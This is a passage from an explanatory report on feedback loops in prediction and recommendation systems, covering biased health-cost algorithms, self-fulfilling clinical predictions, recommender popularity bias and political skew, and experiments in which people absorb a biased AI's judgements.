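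Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but their decisions did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have produced 26.9%.

### How the cost algorithm could create a loop

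The study is strong evidence that bias spread through a proxy. It traced the bias from unequal care to costs, from costs to scores, and from scores to enrolment, but it did not measure whether enrolment then affected later care and costs, which would close the loop.

A feedback loop could form because the algorithm uses the previous year's insurance claims to calculate each score. Patients in the programme see doctors more often, so they may receive more diagnoses and have more routine costs, which could raise their next score. Patients outside it may have unrecorded illnesses. The programme might then keep enrolling the same patients, which would be a feature loop in the classification by Pagan and colleagues.

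Feedback could also shrink the bias. Care management is meant to prevent emergencies, so successful care would lower enrolled patients' costs, while some of the people left out would get higher scores, but only after they became seriously ill and needed expensive care.

A model loop would also require the developer to retrain the algorithm on the altered costs, and the loop would probably be weak. Enrolled patients made up 1.3% of the yearly records in the study and 2.9% of the costs. If the programme changed their costs by a tenth, total costs would change by only about 0.3%. Unequal access to ordinary care affects far more of the data and adds new bias every year, with or without a loop.

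### Changes since 2019

Researchers now check whether a model's target is itself a source of bias. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, tested on models that predict hospital readmission within 30 days, includes the question of whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* explains why this question must be separate from the usual checks. Cost is a reliable, well-measured indicator of how much care people use, so a conventional validation would have approved the algorithm.

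Similar problems can occur without machine learning. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* describes British equations for kidney function that included a correction for ethnicity. Critics have questioned the correction because it may change the estimates for Black patients, and doctors use those estimates to decide who qualifies for specialist care or a transplant.

These are changes in how researchers audit models. They don't show how many health systems have stopped using cost as a measure of need.

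### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

The cost algorithm was wrong about illness, but a prediction can also do harm when it is right, if doctors give less treatment to patients they expect to do badly. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* lists four conditions for this: people find the prediction credible, they act on it, the patient's situation is sensitive to that action, and the prediction comes true as a result.

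In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example. A hospital offers radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer, but wants to treat fewer people because the side effects are severe. It decides to treat only those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it was helping.

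The following table illustrates this example with invented numbers. Radiotherapy does nothing for patients with slow-growing tumours and doubles six-month survival for patients with fast-growing ones. The model predicts that patients with slow-growing tumours will live and those with fast-growing tumours will die.

| Invented patients | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
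| Survivors among 100 with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors among 100 with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| All survivors | 110 | 90 |
| Correct predictions out of 200 | 130 (65%) | 150 (75%) |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients die, and the model had predicted all of those deaths, so its accuracy rises by ten percentage points. Its AUC rises too, because it better separates patients who survive from those who die. A hospital that monitored only these figures would conclude that the model had improved.

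Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved when a model can be both self-fulfilling and harmful in a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital treated either everyone or nobody before deployment, it then treats only patients on one side of a cut-off, and the mix of patients stays the same. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC does not fall after deployment. When a hospital reserves a treatment for patients with a good prognosis, and the treatment harms neither group, the model is always self-fulfilling. It is also harmful if the patients who lose the treatment were benefiting from it. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on past data, so even an excellent validation study can't rule out harm.

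In this setting the new rule changes treatment for only one of the two groups. A higher AUC means the gap in outcomes between the groups has widened, so either the patients with the good prognosis are doing better or those with the bad prognosis are doing worse, depending on whose treatment changed.

| Before the model | After the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Only low-risk patients treated | Harm | Benefit |
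| Nobody treated | Only low-risk patients treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Harm | Benefit |

Numerical experiments with a range of plausible treatment effects also produced harmful self-fulfilling models without extreme assumptions, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. Real hospitals are more complicated, since they rarely treat everyone or nobody and their models use many features. The proof shows that harmful self-fulfilling models can occur but doesn't estimate how common they are.

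In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20% did. A calibration check, which compares predicted probabilities with actual rates, would therefore reveal that something had changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

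But retraining would remove this warning. The new model would predict 20% survival, which is correct for patients who don't get radiotherapy, and the hospital would keep withholding it. The new model would be stable in the sense used in performative prediction. The survival gap between the groups would grow from 30 to 50 percentage points in one round and then stay there.

Doctors sometimes give patients less treatment because their predicted outcome is poor. Prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, are intended to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Withholding treatment may well be right for many of these patients, but once doctors stop treating them, doctors can no longer tell from the records whether treatment would have helped.

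*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In its hypothetical case, a hospital refuses ECMO to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. A model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so none of them get ECMO, and they die. The retrained model then predicts 0%. If ECMO technology later improves enough to save some of these patients, the hospital won't find out.

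When doctors withhold ECMO because a patient is predicted to die, and the patient dies, the record is the same whether or not ECMO would have saved them. For this reason, *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts a prediction as self-fulfilling even when it changes only how a patient dies. That patient is no worse off, but doctors still lose the chance to learn whether the prediction was right.

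### Retraining on false alarms

In the radiotherapy example, the harm stays within one group of patients. It can spread to others if each retraining changes which patients the model flags. In 2018, *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* noted that nobody had yet observed feedback loops of this kind in healthcare. The main evidence that they could grow comes from simulation.

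*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) uses 31,269 intensive care records from a Boston hospital, where about 10% of patients died. It assumes that when a model wrongly predicts death and the doctor believes the prediction, the patient gets palliative care instead of treatment and dies. A patient who would have survived is therefore recorded as a death, and the next version of the model learns from that record. When the model misses a death, the record stays the same, because the patient gets treatment and dies anyway.

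In one experiment, researchers updated a model every year from the late 1990s to 2019. The updated model did much better than one trained only on the earliest data when there was no feedback, but worse when there was. In another experiment, the model initially flagged 20% of survivors as likely to die. This false-positive rate rose with each update, while the AUC remained stable. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it doesn't change if the model predicts death for more patients but keeps them in the same order.

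A simplified calculation shows how the errors can accumulate. Suppose a hospital sets the cut-off after every round so that the model flags 20% of recorded survivors. Patients who died after a false alarm no longer count as survivors, so the hospital doesn't count them as errors and the new cut-off makes room for more. If the ranking of patients stays the same and each cut-off uses only the latest records, then

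next false-positive rate = 0.2 + 0.8 × trust × present false-positive rate,

where trust is the share of false alarms that doctors follow. This is the simple loop equation again, with a gain of 0.8 × trust.

| Share of false alarms that doctors follow | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 24% | 24.8% | 25% |
| 50% | 20% | 28% | 31.2% | 33.3% |
| 100% | 20% | 36% | 48.8% | 100% |

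Adam and colleagues likewise found that the false-positive rate grew uncontrollably when doctors followed every prediction, but much less when doctors were somewhat sceptical. Keeping the cut-off fixed made the problem worse, so resetting it is not the only cause.

The simulation describes a worst case. In a group of 1,000 patients, 900 of whom would otherwise survive, a false-positive rate of 20% means 180 false alarms. If doctors believed every alarm and all 180 patients died, deaths would rise from 100 to 280. A real hospital would surely notice that increase. A loop that affected only a few patients would be harder to detect, but it would also corrupt fewer records.

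False alarms rose fastest when the researchers adjusted the model using only the newest batch of records, and more slowly when they included all the old ones. Refitting the model on the past year alone was among the worst options, yet earlier research on the same hospital had found this approach the best way to adapt to a 2008 change in its record system. Recent data are the most relevant when medicine or record-keeping changes, but they are also the most affected by the model.

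### Predictions that prevent what they predict

The opposite happens when a high-risk prediction leads to more treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a severe reaction to infection. Staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevent the drop in blood pressure. The prediction is self-defeating and looks like a false alarm in the records.

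Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients would have a crisis under ordinary care, and an alert reduces the number to 15. The model's prediction of a 40% risk now looks too high, and after retraining on the new records, it predicts 15%. If the hospital sends alerts only above 30%, it stops sending them for these patients, and the number of crises goes back up to 40. Retraining on those records restores the alerts. The hospital could alternate between protecting these patients and neglecting them, much as police patrols may leave an area once they have reduced its recorded crime.

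Self-defeating predictions can also shift care between groups. If staff respond promptly to alerts about one group and slowly to alerts about another, retraining lowers predicted risk mainly for the first group, because prompt care prevented more of the outcomes the model was trained to predict. A larger share of later alerts would then be for the neglected group, but the patients who lost their alerts would still need them.

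In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid and colleagues (2023) used data from 130,000 critical care admissions at health systems in New York and Boston to simulate deploying predictive models. They tested retraining a model after use, building a new model where another is already in use, and using two models at once. Deployment could make the models perform worse by changing the conditions they had learned from.

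In the last two situations, a model can deteriorate even if nobody retrains it on the results of its own predictions. If a sepsis alert saves patients with low blood pressure, a separate model that predicts death may learn that low blood pressure is less dangerous than it is. It would then underestimate the risk at a hospital without the alert, or on a day when the alert failed. Vaid calls this "a model-eat-model world" and warns of false alarms, unnecessary tests and higher costs.

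Poor accuracy after deployment can therefore reflect a poor model, successful treatment, or both. More than a hundred American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a later test on 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that successful treatment might partly explain results like these. But it is unlikely to explain the whole result. If the model could identify 70 of every 100 coming cases, staff would have had to prevent 55 of those 70 for it to seem to catch only a third of the remaining cases.

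### Recording the treatment

Developers can reduce both problems by including treatment in the model. A method called prediction under intervention estimates how a patient would fare with and without a specified treatment. In the invented radiotherapy data, it should estimate that patients with fast-growing tumours have a 40% chance of survival with treatment and a 20% chance without. The hospital could then see that it was withholding treatment from the patients who would benefit.

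The estimates can be wrong because doctors may give a treatment to stronger patients for reasons they don't record, which makes it look more effective than it is. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend training these models on randomised trials where possible, because ordinary records require strong assumptions about such hidden differences. A strict treatment rule adds to the problem, because once no patient with a fast-growing tumour gets radiotherapy, evidence about its benefit can come only from older records or other hospitals.

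Vaid recommends that health systems also track which patients a prediction has affected. Developers could then give those patients' outcomes less weight in retraining, as *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests. This leaves less data to learn from, and the loss grows as more doctors use the model. The article also suggests learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a predicted poor outcome. Those patients are informative, but doctors probably chose to treat them because they seemed more likely to recover.

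### Holding out patients

A hospital could instead hide the predictions for a randomly chosen group of patients, so that doctors would treat them as they would have without the model. These patients' records would then show the risk under ordinary care.

Hiding a model's predictions from doctors harms patients only if the model helps them. Suppose the hospital in the sepsis example has 2,000 high-risk patients a year and hides the alert for a random 5% of them. The hospital could use these 100 patients to estimate the untreated risk with a margin of error of about ten percentage points, but they would have about 25 more crises than if their doctors had seen the alerts. In the radiotherapy example, by contrast, patients with fast-growing tumours would live longer if the hospital hid the model's predictions from their doctors.

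A hold-out group is easiest to justify while doctors don't know whether the model helps. Once they have good evidence that it does, hiding an alert means knowingly exposing some patients to avoidable harm to get better data. Adam and colleagues reject the related idea of adding randomness to the model's decisions, because clinicians would lose trust in a system that gave different results for similar patients. They propose discarding records whose outcomes the model may have altered. This adds no risk for patients, but the developer has to guess which records to discard.

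### Testing the decision, not the prediction

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test. Researchers randomly choose which doctors or hospital units get access to the model, then compare how patients fare in the two groups. The trial measures the benefit or harm of the whole policy, including whether doctors follow the predictions. Comparing survival before and after deployment is much cheaper, but other treatments and policies may have changed at the same time.

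Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that guidance from the American and European medicines agencies calls for monitoring after deployment but concentrates on predictive performance. Balcarcel and colleagues write that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, doesn't require developers to report how predictions and the resulting treatments might affect later performance.

Trials are expensive, hard to organise and sometimes unethical. They can also take several years, by which time patients and treatments may have changed enough that the model needs retraining. The trial result applies to the old version, so the hospital has to decide whether the new one is different enough to need another trial.

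## Recommendation systems: how what is shown shapes what is chosen

Recommendation systems, or recommenders, choose which videos, posts, films or products to show each person, and in what order. A platform can't observe how someone would have reacted to a video it never showed them, so its records are another case of selective labels.

The feedback loop has three steps. The recommender ranks the available items by how much a user is likely to want them. The user sees, and can click on, only the top of the list. The platform then uses the clicks, viewing times or ratings to produce later rankings. A click is added both to the user's history, which affects their next recommendations, and to the data the platform uses to retrain the model that serves everyone. Pagan and colleagues call the loop through the user's history a feature loop and the loop through retraining a model loop.

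According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), this cycle makes even small distortions compound. Many simulations support that claim, but studies of working platforms have more mixed results, partly because they measure different things.

### One early click

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to show popular items more often than users' interest in them warrants. It can arise even when the popular items are no better than the others.

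Suppose a streaming service lists two new films, A and B, which viewers would like equally. It puts the film with more clicks first and chooses the order at random if they are tied. People click more on items near the top of a list. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) approximates this effect with a click rate proportional to *n*^(−0.8) for the item in position *n*. The second film gets 2^(−0.8), or 0.57, clicks for each click on the first, so the top film gets 63.5% of all clicks.

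The first visitor happens to click on A, which moves to the top. B now has a 36.5/63.5, or 57%, chance of ever drawing level, and if it does, the two films have equal chances again. That click therefore gives A a 43% + ½ × 57% = 71% chance of ending up permanently in the lead. Whichever film ends up there will get about 635 of every 1,000 clicks, and a model trained on those clicks would rate it 1.74 times as appealing as the other.

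The winner's share stops growing at 63.5% because first place gives a film a fixed advantage. If the page had room for only one film, A would get every click, much as a top-ranked area can get every patrol.

### Simulations of repeated retraining

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, every user multiplied how much they expected to like each item by the click rate for its position, and picked the item with the highest result. An item in second place therefore had to be 74% more appealing than the one in first place to be picked. On average, users knew 98% of an item's value to them in advance.

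The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with an ideal one based on everyone's true tastes. They paired each user with the most similar user according to the recommender, then calculated what share of the items used by either person had been used by both. If this overlap was higher than under the ideal recommender, the system had made people's behaviour more alike than their tastes justified.

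When the researchers trained each recommender only once, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. But when they retrained it every round, the overlap kept growing, with no matching gain in how much users liked what they chose. The users who lost most compared with the ideal generally overlapped most with their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that these may be people with minority tastes, which a simplified model of preferences captures badly.

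Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started with about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users of the website MovieLens. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender, let simulated users accept some of its suggestions, and added the results to the data. They measured popularity bias by the average popularity of the recommended films. This average rose under all three recommenders they tested, while the share of films recommended to at least one user fell.

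Their formula for one round is

new average popularity = old average + *K*θ / (*N* + *K*),

where *N* is the number of ratings in the data, *K* is the number added, and θ is how much more popular the recommended films are than the films already in the data. If the recommended films have 500 more ratings on average, adding 10,000 ratings to a million raises the average by about five.

The formula assumes that θ is positive in every round and that the accepted films are as popular as the recommended ones. The simulation makes a similar assumption, because a user's chance of accepting a film depends only on its rank. Users are no less likely to accept a popular film when it doesn't suit them, so these results show how the loop behaves when users' tastes don't counteract it.

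Women fared worse than men in this simulation. They made up 28% of the users and supplied 25% of the ratings, so the recommended films were more likely to be ones that men had rated. Women's recorded mix of genres moved further from its starting point than men's did, and towards the average of the whole population. Mansoury and colleagues stress that only the recorded profiles changed, not what anyone liked. But the recommender works from those profiles, so it would serve women's actual tastes less well.

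The starting data may also contain effects of an earlier feedback loop. Chaney and colleagues point out that MovieLens recommends films to its users, so its ratings partly reflect what an earlier recommender showed them.

### Results that depend on the assumptions

Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, repeated Chaney and colleagues' simulation and found that its main result depended on how users were paired. When they changed one line of code among hundreds to pair users by their true tastes instead of the recommender's changing estimates, two of the recommenders made behaviour less similar than the ideal recommender did. Both ways of pairing users are reasonable, so the claim that retraining makes people too similar is less secure than it first appears. The reversal doesn't affect the finding that popularity bias rises, which Mansoury and colleagues measured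 differently.

In other simulations, people's choices narrow because of how the people themselves behave. Winecoff and colleagues describe one by Jiang and others in which people like an item more each time they use it, and the recommender changes only how fast their interests narrow. In another, by Aridor and others, people differ in how willing they are to take risks, and trying one item changes their beliefs about others. Recommendations make each person's choices narrow less, but make different people's choices more alike.

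Pagan and colleagues simulated each of their five feedback loops separately to isolate the effects of different assumptions. In the simulations, a platform decides whether to recommend one item to each of 1,000 users, whose interest in it ranges from 0 to 1. The users are split into two groups, and in most of the simulations average interest starts at 0.7 in one group and 0.3 in the other.

| Loop | Assumption about users | Result |
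|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Tastes are fixed, but people leave if they don't get the recommendation, and newcomers join each group in proportion to its size | The less interested group shrinks from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | A recommendation raises interest, and the lack of one lowers it | Interests move to the extremes, and the gap between the groups widens |
| Feature | Tastes are fixed, and clicks reveal them accurately | An initial underestimate of one group's interest, by 0.2, disappears |
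| Outcome | Tastes are fixed, but a recommendation makes a click likelier | Predicted interest ends up about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other |
| Model | Tastes are fixed, and the platform learns only from people who got the recommendation | Predictions soon become accurate for the keener group, but take much longer for the other |

Only the individual loop changes what people want. In the outcome loop, users can keep getting recommendations for things that don't interest them because they clicked on similar things before.

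The feature loop dampens itself only because clicks are accurate evidence of taste. In the two-film example, clicks depend partly on position, so new data repeat the error instead of correcting it. The model loop also corrects itself eventually, but only because random noise occasionally leads the platform to recommend the item to someone in the neglected group.

### Automated accounts on YouTube and TikTok

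Viewing records from a real platform reflect both the recommender's influence and the viewer's own choices. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) separated the two by using automated accounts that copied the viewing of 125 real people, most of them regular viewers of far-right videos.

For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, which gave YouTube the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed recommendations instead. One took the top suggestion in the sidebar, another took a random one from the sidebar, and the third took a random one from the homepage.

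On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bots that copied real people. The difference was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. A smaller test with viewers of far-left videos gave similar results.

A bot that always takes the top suggestion runs the personal-history loop without any human choice. These bots drifted towards the centre, whereas they should have moved towards the extremes if the loop amplified partisanship. In a second experiment, bots switched from far-right to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions had almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, although a few remained on the homepage after 90. The personal-history loop therefore seems to have a gain below 1 for political slant, at least in the sidebar.

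Hosseinmardi and colleagues also scored videos by popularity, and found that following recommendations did not consistently lead to more or less popular videos. This is some evidence against strong popularity bias in individual recommendations on YouTube. But the bots watched far too few videos to affect the shared model, so the experiment could not detect popularity bias that builds up through retraining.

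The study treats what people watched as their own preference, but YouTube's earlier recommendations may have helped form their habits. The results also apply only to desktop viewing after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce viewing of borderline content.

In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 one-week tests with new accounts. Most accounts watched up to 400 videos favouring one party, then watched what TikTok's main feed showed them. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content matching their side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than the Republican ones did, and most of it attacked Democrats. Likes, views and other visible measures of engagement did not explain the difference,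 and the researchers could not determine its cause.

Within each test, political recommendations jumped after the training videos and then declined, though never to the level of untrained accounts. This loop also seems to partly dampen itself. Over the 27 weeks of the study, partisan accounts received increasingly one-sided content. The accounts' viewing history can't explain that trend, because the researchers created new accounts every week. The platform's model, the available videos or other users' behaviour must have changed.

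### Experiments with people

Bots can show what a platform recommends, but not how those recommendations affect people's views. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, a balanced recommender offered two videos from each side, while a slanted one offered three from the same side as the video just watched and one from the other.

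The slanted recommender changed what people watched, raising the liberal share of liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowering the liberal share of conservatives' choices by 12. Their opinions hardly moved. Most effects were indistinguishable from zero, even though the experiments could reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exceptions came from one study of the minimum wage, where the slanted recommender made conservatives 0.03 more conservative, and moderates 0.05 more conservative if their first video was conservative. In the fourth experiment, a sequence of videos that became steadily more extreme had no more effect than a sequence whose videos were all equally extreme.

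This is good evidence against a quick individual loop on these two issues. It is much weaker evidence against a model loop, which needs only a change in clicks. If a platform retrained on these choices, its data would show liberals choosing more liberal videos. The new model could then treat the effect of the platform's own slant as their taste, even if nobody had changed their mind.

Other experiments have found effects on opinion. In *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, Epstein and Flores (2024) used a YouTube simulator with 1,463 American voters and found that a sequence of videos favouring one candidate shifted their opinions and voting preferences. Views about a candidate may be easier to change than views about gun control.

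The strongest recent evidence comes from an experiment on X. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned users, with a main sample of 4,965, to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching had no significant effect on party identification or on hostility between supporters of the two parties.

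Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts that people follow. Among previous users of the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. People keep following such accounts when they turn the algorithm off, so the accounts' posts appear in their chronological feed. Recommendations can therefore affect what a user sees even after the algorithm is turned off. People who started on the chronological feed may also differ in other ways from those who started on the algorithm, since the chronological feed was not the default and only 24% of participants had been using it.

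Rankings can also reduce division. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms, four of them designed to reduce polarisation, in a large field experiment. It found statistically significant effects on polarisation, positive experiences and the time people spent on the platform.

### Why platform studies often find less

The simulations and the platform studies mostly measure different outcomes. The simulations by Chaney and colleagues and by Mansoury and colleagues measured whether people's choices became too similar or too concentrated on popular items, while most of the platform studies measured political slant or opinions. A platform could have strong popularity bias and still push partisan viewers towards the centre, particularly if the most popular videos are moderate.

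Real users also have more ways to resist a recommender's influence than simulated users do. In the experiments by Liu, Hu and colleagues, people chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than if they had chosen at random, whichever recommender they had. People also reach videos through links on other websites. Commercial platforms adjust their recommenders in response to criticism, while simulated recommenders keep repeating the same procedure.

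Some of the difference may come from effects that short studies can't detect. Participants in the YouTube experiments watched for 23 minutes on average. Liu, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed the effects of exposure over months or years, or effects on a small group of especially susceptible people. The experiment on X shows that studies can also miss effects that persist from earlier use if they only switch an algorithm off.

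Even a long experiment on users may miss changes that affect everyone. If the group that sees a new ranking and the control group share a model trained on data from both, any bias that builds up in the model affects both groups. The trial of crime forecasts in Los Angeles had the same weakness.

Creators may also change what they post in response to the ranking. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected posts that made users feel worse about their political opponents. It notes that experiments on users do not account for the possibility that such a ranking encourages people to write more divisive posts, which would then be available to every reader.

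### Correcting for exposure

One way to weaken the loop is inverse propensity weighting, which *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) applied to recommenders. It divides each click by the user's chance of seeing the item, much as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator weights police records.

In the two-film example, A gets 635 clicks in first place and B gets 365 in second. If the lower click rate in second place reflects only a lower chance that people notice the film, the corrected figures are 635 / 1 = 635 for A and 365 / 0.574 = 636 for B. The model would then rate the films equally, as it should.

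The correction becomes unreliable when exposure is rare. Under the same formula, a click on the item in position 100 counts about 40 times as much as a click on the top item, so five accidental clicks would count as 200. The recommender might then promote an item that hardly anyone wants. Platforms can avoid this by limiting the weights, but that leaves some of the bias in place. They also need to know the exposure probabilities or, as *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2023) explains, estimate them from other information about users and items. The correction can't help items the platform has never shown, because they have no clicks to weight.

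Correcting for bias doesn't always make recommendations less relevant. In a preliminary test with repeated retraining, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make users' behaviour less alike and give them items they liked more. But evidence over several rounds of retraining is scarce. According to *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, researchers test most methods for reducing bias on a single round of data.

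### Random exposure and its cost

Platforms can do something similar to exploratory lending by showing some items at random, or by favouring items whose appeal is uncertain. If the streaming service randomised the order of the two films until it had 1,000 clicks, each film would get about half of them, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. That would be enough to show that A's earlier lead came from its position. Viewers would be no worse off, because the films are equally good. In a real catalogue, many of the randomly chosen items would be worse than the ones they replaced.

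*PIE* (2023) measured how exploration affects engagement in a live test on a large video recommender. Showing people more videos that the recommender was uncertain about reduced their engagement by 0.53%. But the resulting data helped other users. When the recommender learned from it, engagement rose by 0.28% among people who saw none of the exploratory videos. The people who did see them also benefited in one way, since a measure of connections between users and creators rose by 0.55%.

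A standard A/B test, which compares two versions of a recommender on separate groups of users, can understate the benefits of exploration. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) points out that if exploration in one group uncovers a good new video, the recommender can show it to the other group too, which hides the advantage. The researchers therefore divided the videos as well as the users between the two versions. In live experiments on a short-video platform, they found that exploration enlarged the pool of content, which they linked to a better long-term experience for users.

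The existing recommender has another advantage in such tests because it has shaped the data that both versions depend on. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe this problem at the gaming platform Roblox, where they work. They report that A/B tests often favour the version already in use and underestimate a new one that serves only a small share of users. A company might therefore reject a recommender with less popularity bias even if it would work better once everyone used it.

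## Experiments on people who learn from a biased AI

In the loops described so far, people pass on a system's bias mainly through actions such as patrolling an area, refusing a loan or clicking on the first film in a list. The bias may also affect their own judgement, so that after working with the system for long enough, they start to make its errors without its help. Many models learn from labels that people supply, so these errors could then enter the next model's training data.

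*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) is the fullest test of this idea, with a series of experiments on 1,401 participants. The main experiment follows a small bias from people to a model and then to other people.

### From people to a model and back

Fifty participants each looked at 100 arrays of 12 faces and judged whether the faces in each array were, on average, more sad or more happy. Each array appeared for half a second. The faces came from a set of 50 that blended sad and happy expressions in different proportions, so every array had a correct answer. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" for 53.1% of all arrays. The study measures bias as the distance from 50%, so their bias was about 3 percentage points.

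The researchers then trained a convolutional neural network, a common type of model for images, on these 5,000 answers. They tested it on 300 new arrays, half of them more sad, and it classified 65.3% as more sad. The same network was 96% accurate and almost unbiased when they trained it on the correct answers, so its design alone did not cause the bias.

In the third stage, 50 new participants first judged 150 arrays alone and chose "more sad" for 49.9% of them. For each of 300 more arrays, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change theirs. When the two disagreed, participants switched 32.7% of the time.

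More importantly, participants now chose "more sad" for 56.3% of arrays in their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer. The figure rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. They could not have been copying the network's answer to that array, so they must have picked up its general tendency from earlier ones.

### Why training enlarged the skew

Training multiplied the bias by about five in the faces experiment, while in the science test described earlier it multiplied the gap between groups by at most 1.09. The two measures differ, and the labels in the faces experiment were also very noisy. Participants had only half a second to look, and 63% of their answers were correct.

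Glickman and Sharot tested the effect of noise by training the network on four sets of labels.

| Training labels | Share of labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct answers, with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers with a slight skew | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

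A 3-point skew in the labels stayed at 3 points in the network's output when the labels were otherwise accurate, but when the labels were random, the network classified every array as more sad.

Always guessing the majority answer is the most accurate strategy when no other information helps predict the label. Suppose the labels are random but 53 of every 100 are "more sad". A model that answered "more sad" at random 53% of the time would match the label 0.53² + 0.47², or 50.2%, of the time. A model that always answered "more sad" would match it 53% of the time. Training maximizes accuracy, so it produces the second model, even though the first has the same bias as the data.

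Participants' real answers were neither random nor fully accurate. An invented example shows how a model trained on such answers can call more arrays sad than people do, without calling all of them sad. Of 100 arrays, 35 are clearly sad, 35 are clearly happy and 30 are too close to judge. People label the clear ones correctly and call 18 of the 30 close ones sad, for a total of 53 sad labels. The model can't predict which close arrays people will call sad, so its best guess for each is the more common label, "more sad", and it gives that answer for 35 + 30 = 65 arrays.

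In this example, the amplification comes from turning a probability into a single answer. If the model instead output a 60% chance of "more sad" for each close array, its average over all 100 would still be 53%. A large panel of people voting on each array would also increase the skew, because the 60% majority would win almost every vote on the close arrays.

### The AI's answers and the AI label

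For comparison, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with people. Fifty participants saw 100 arrays with answers from the first group, then judged ten new arrays alone. They chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly different from the first group's 53.1%. Another 50 people then worked with these human answers as others had worked with the network's. Their own judgements did not become significantly more biased.

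This comparison changes two things at once, because the network's answers were more biased than the human ones and participants knew an AI had produced them. The researchers therefore ran two more groups of 50 with the labels swapped. One saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, and the other saw human answers but believed they came from an AI.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Switched after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" answers from baseline |
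|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
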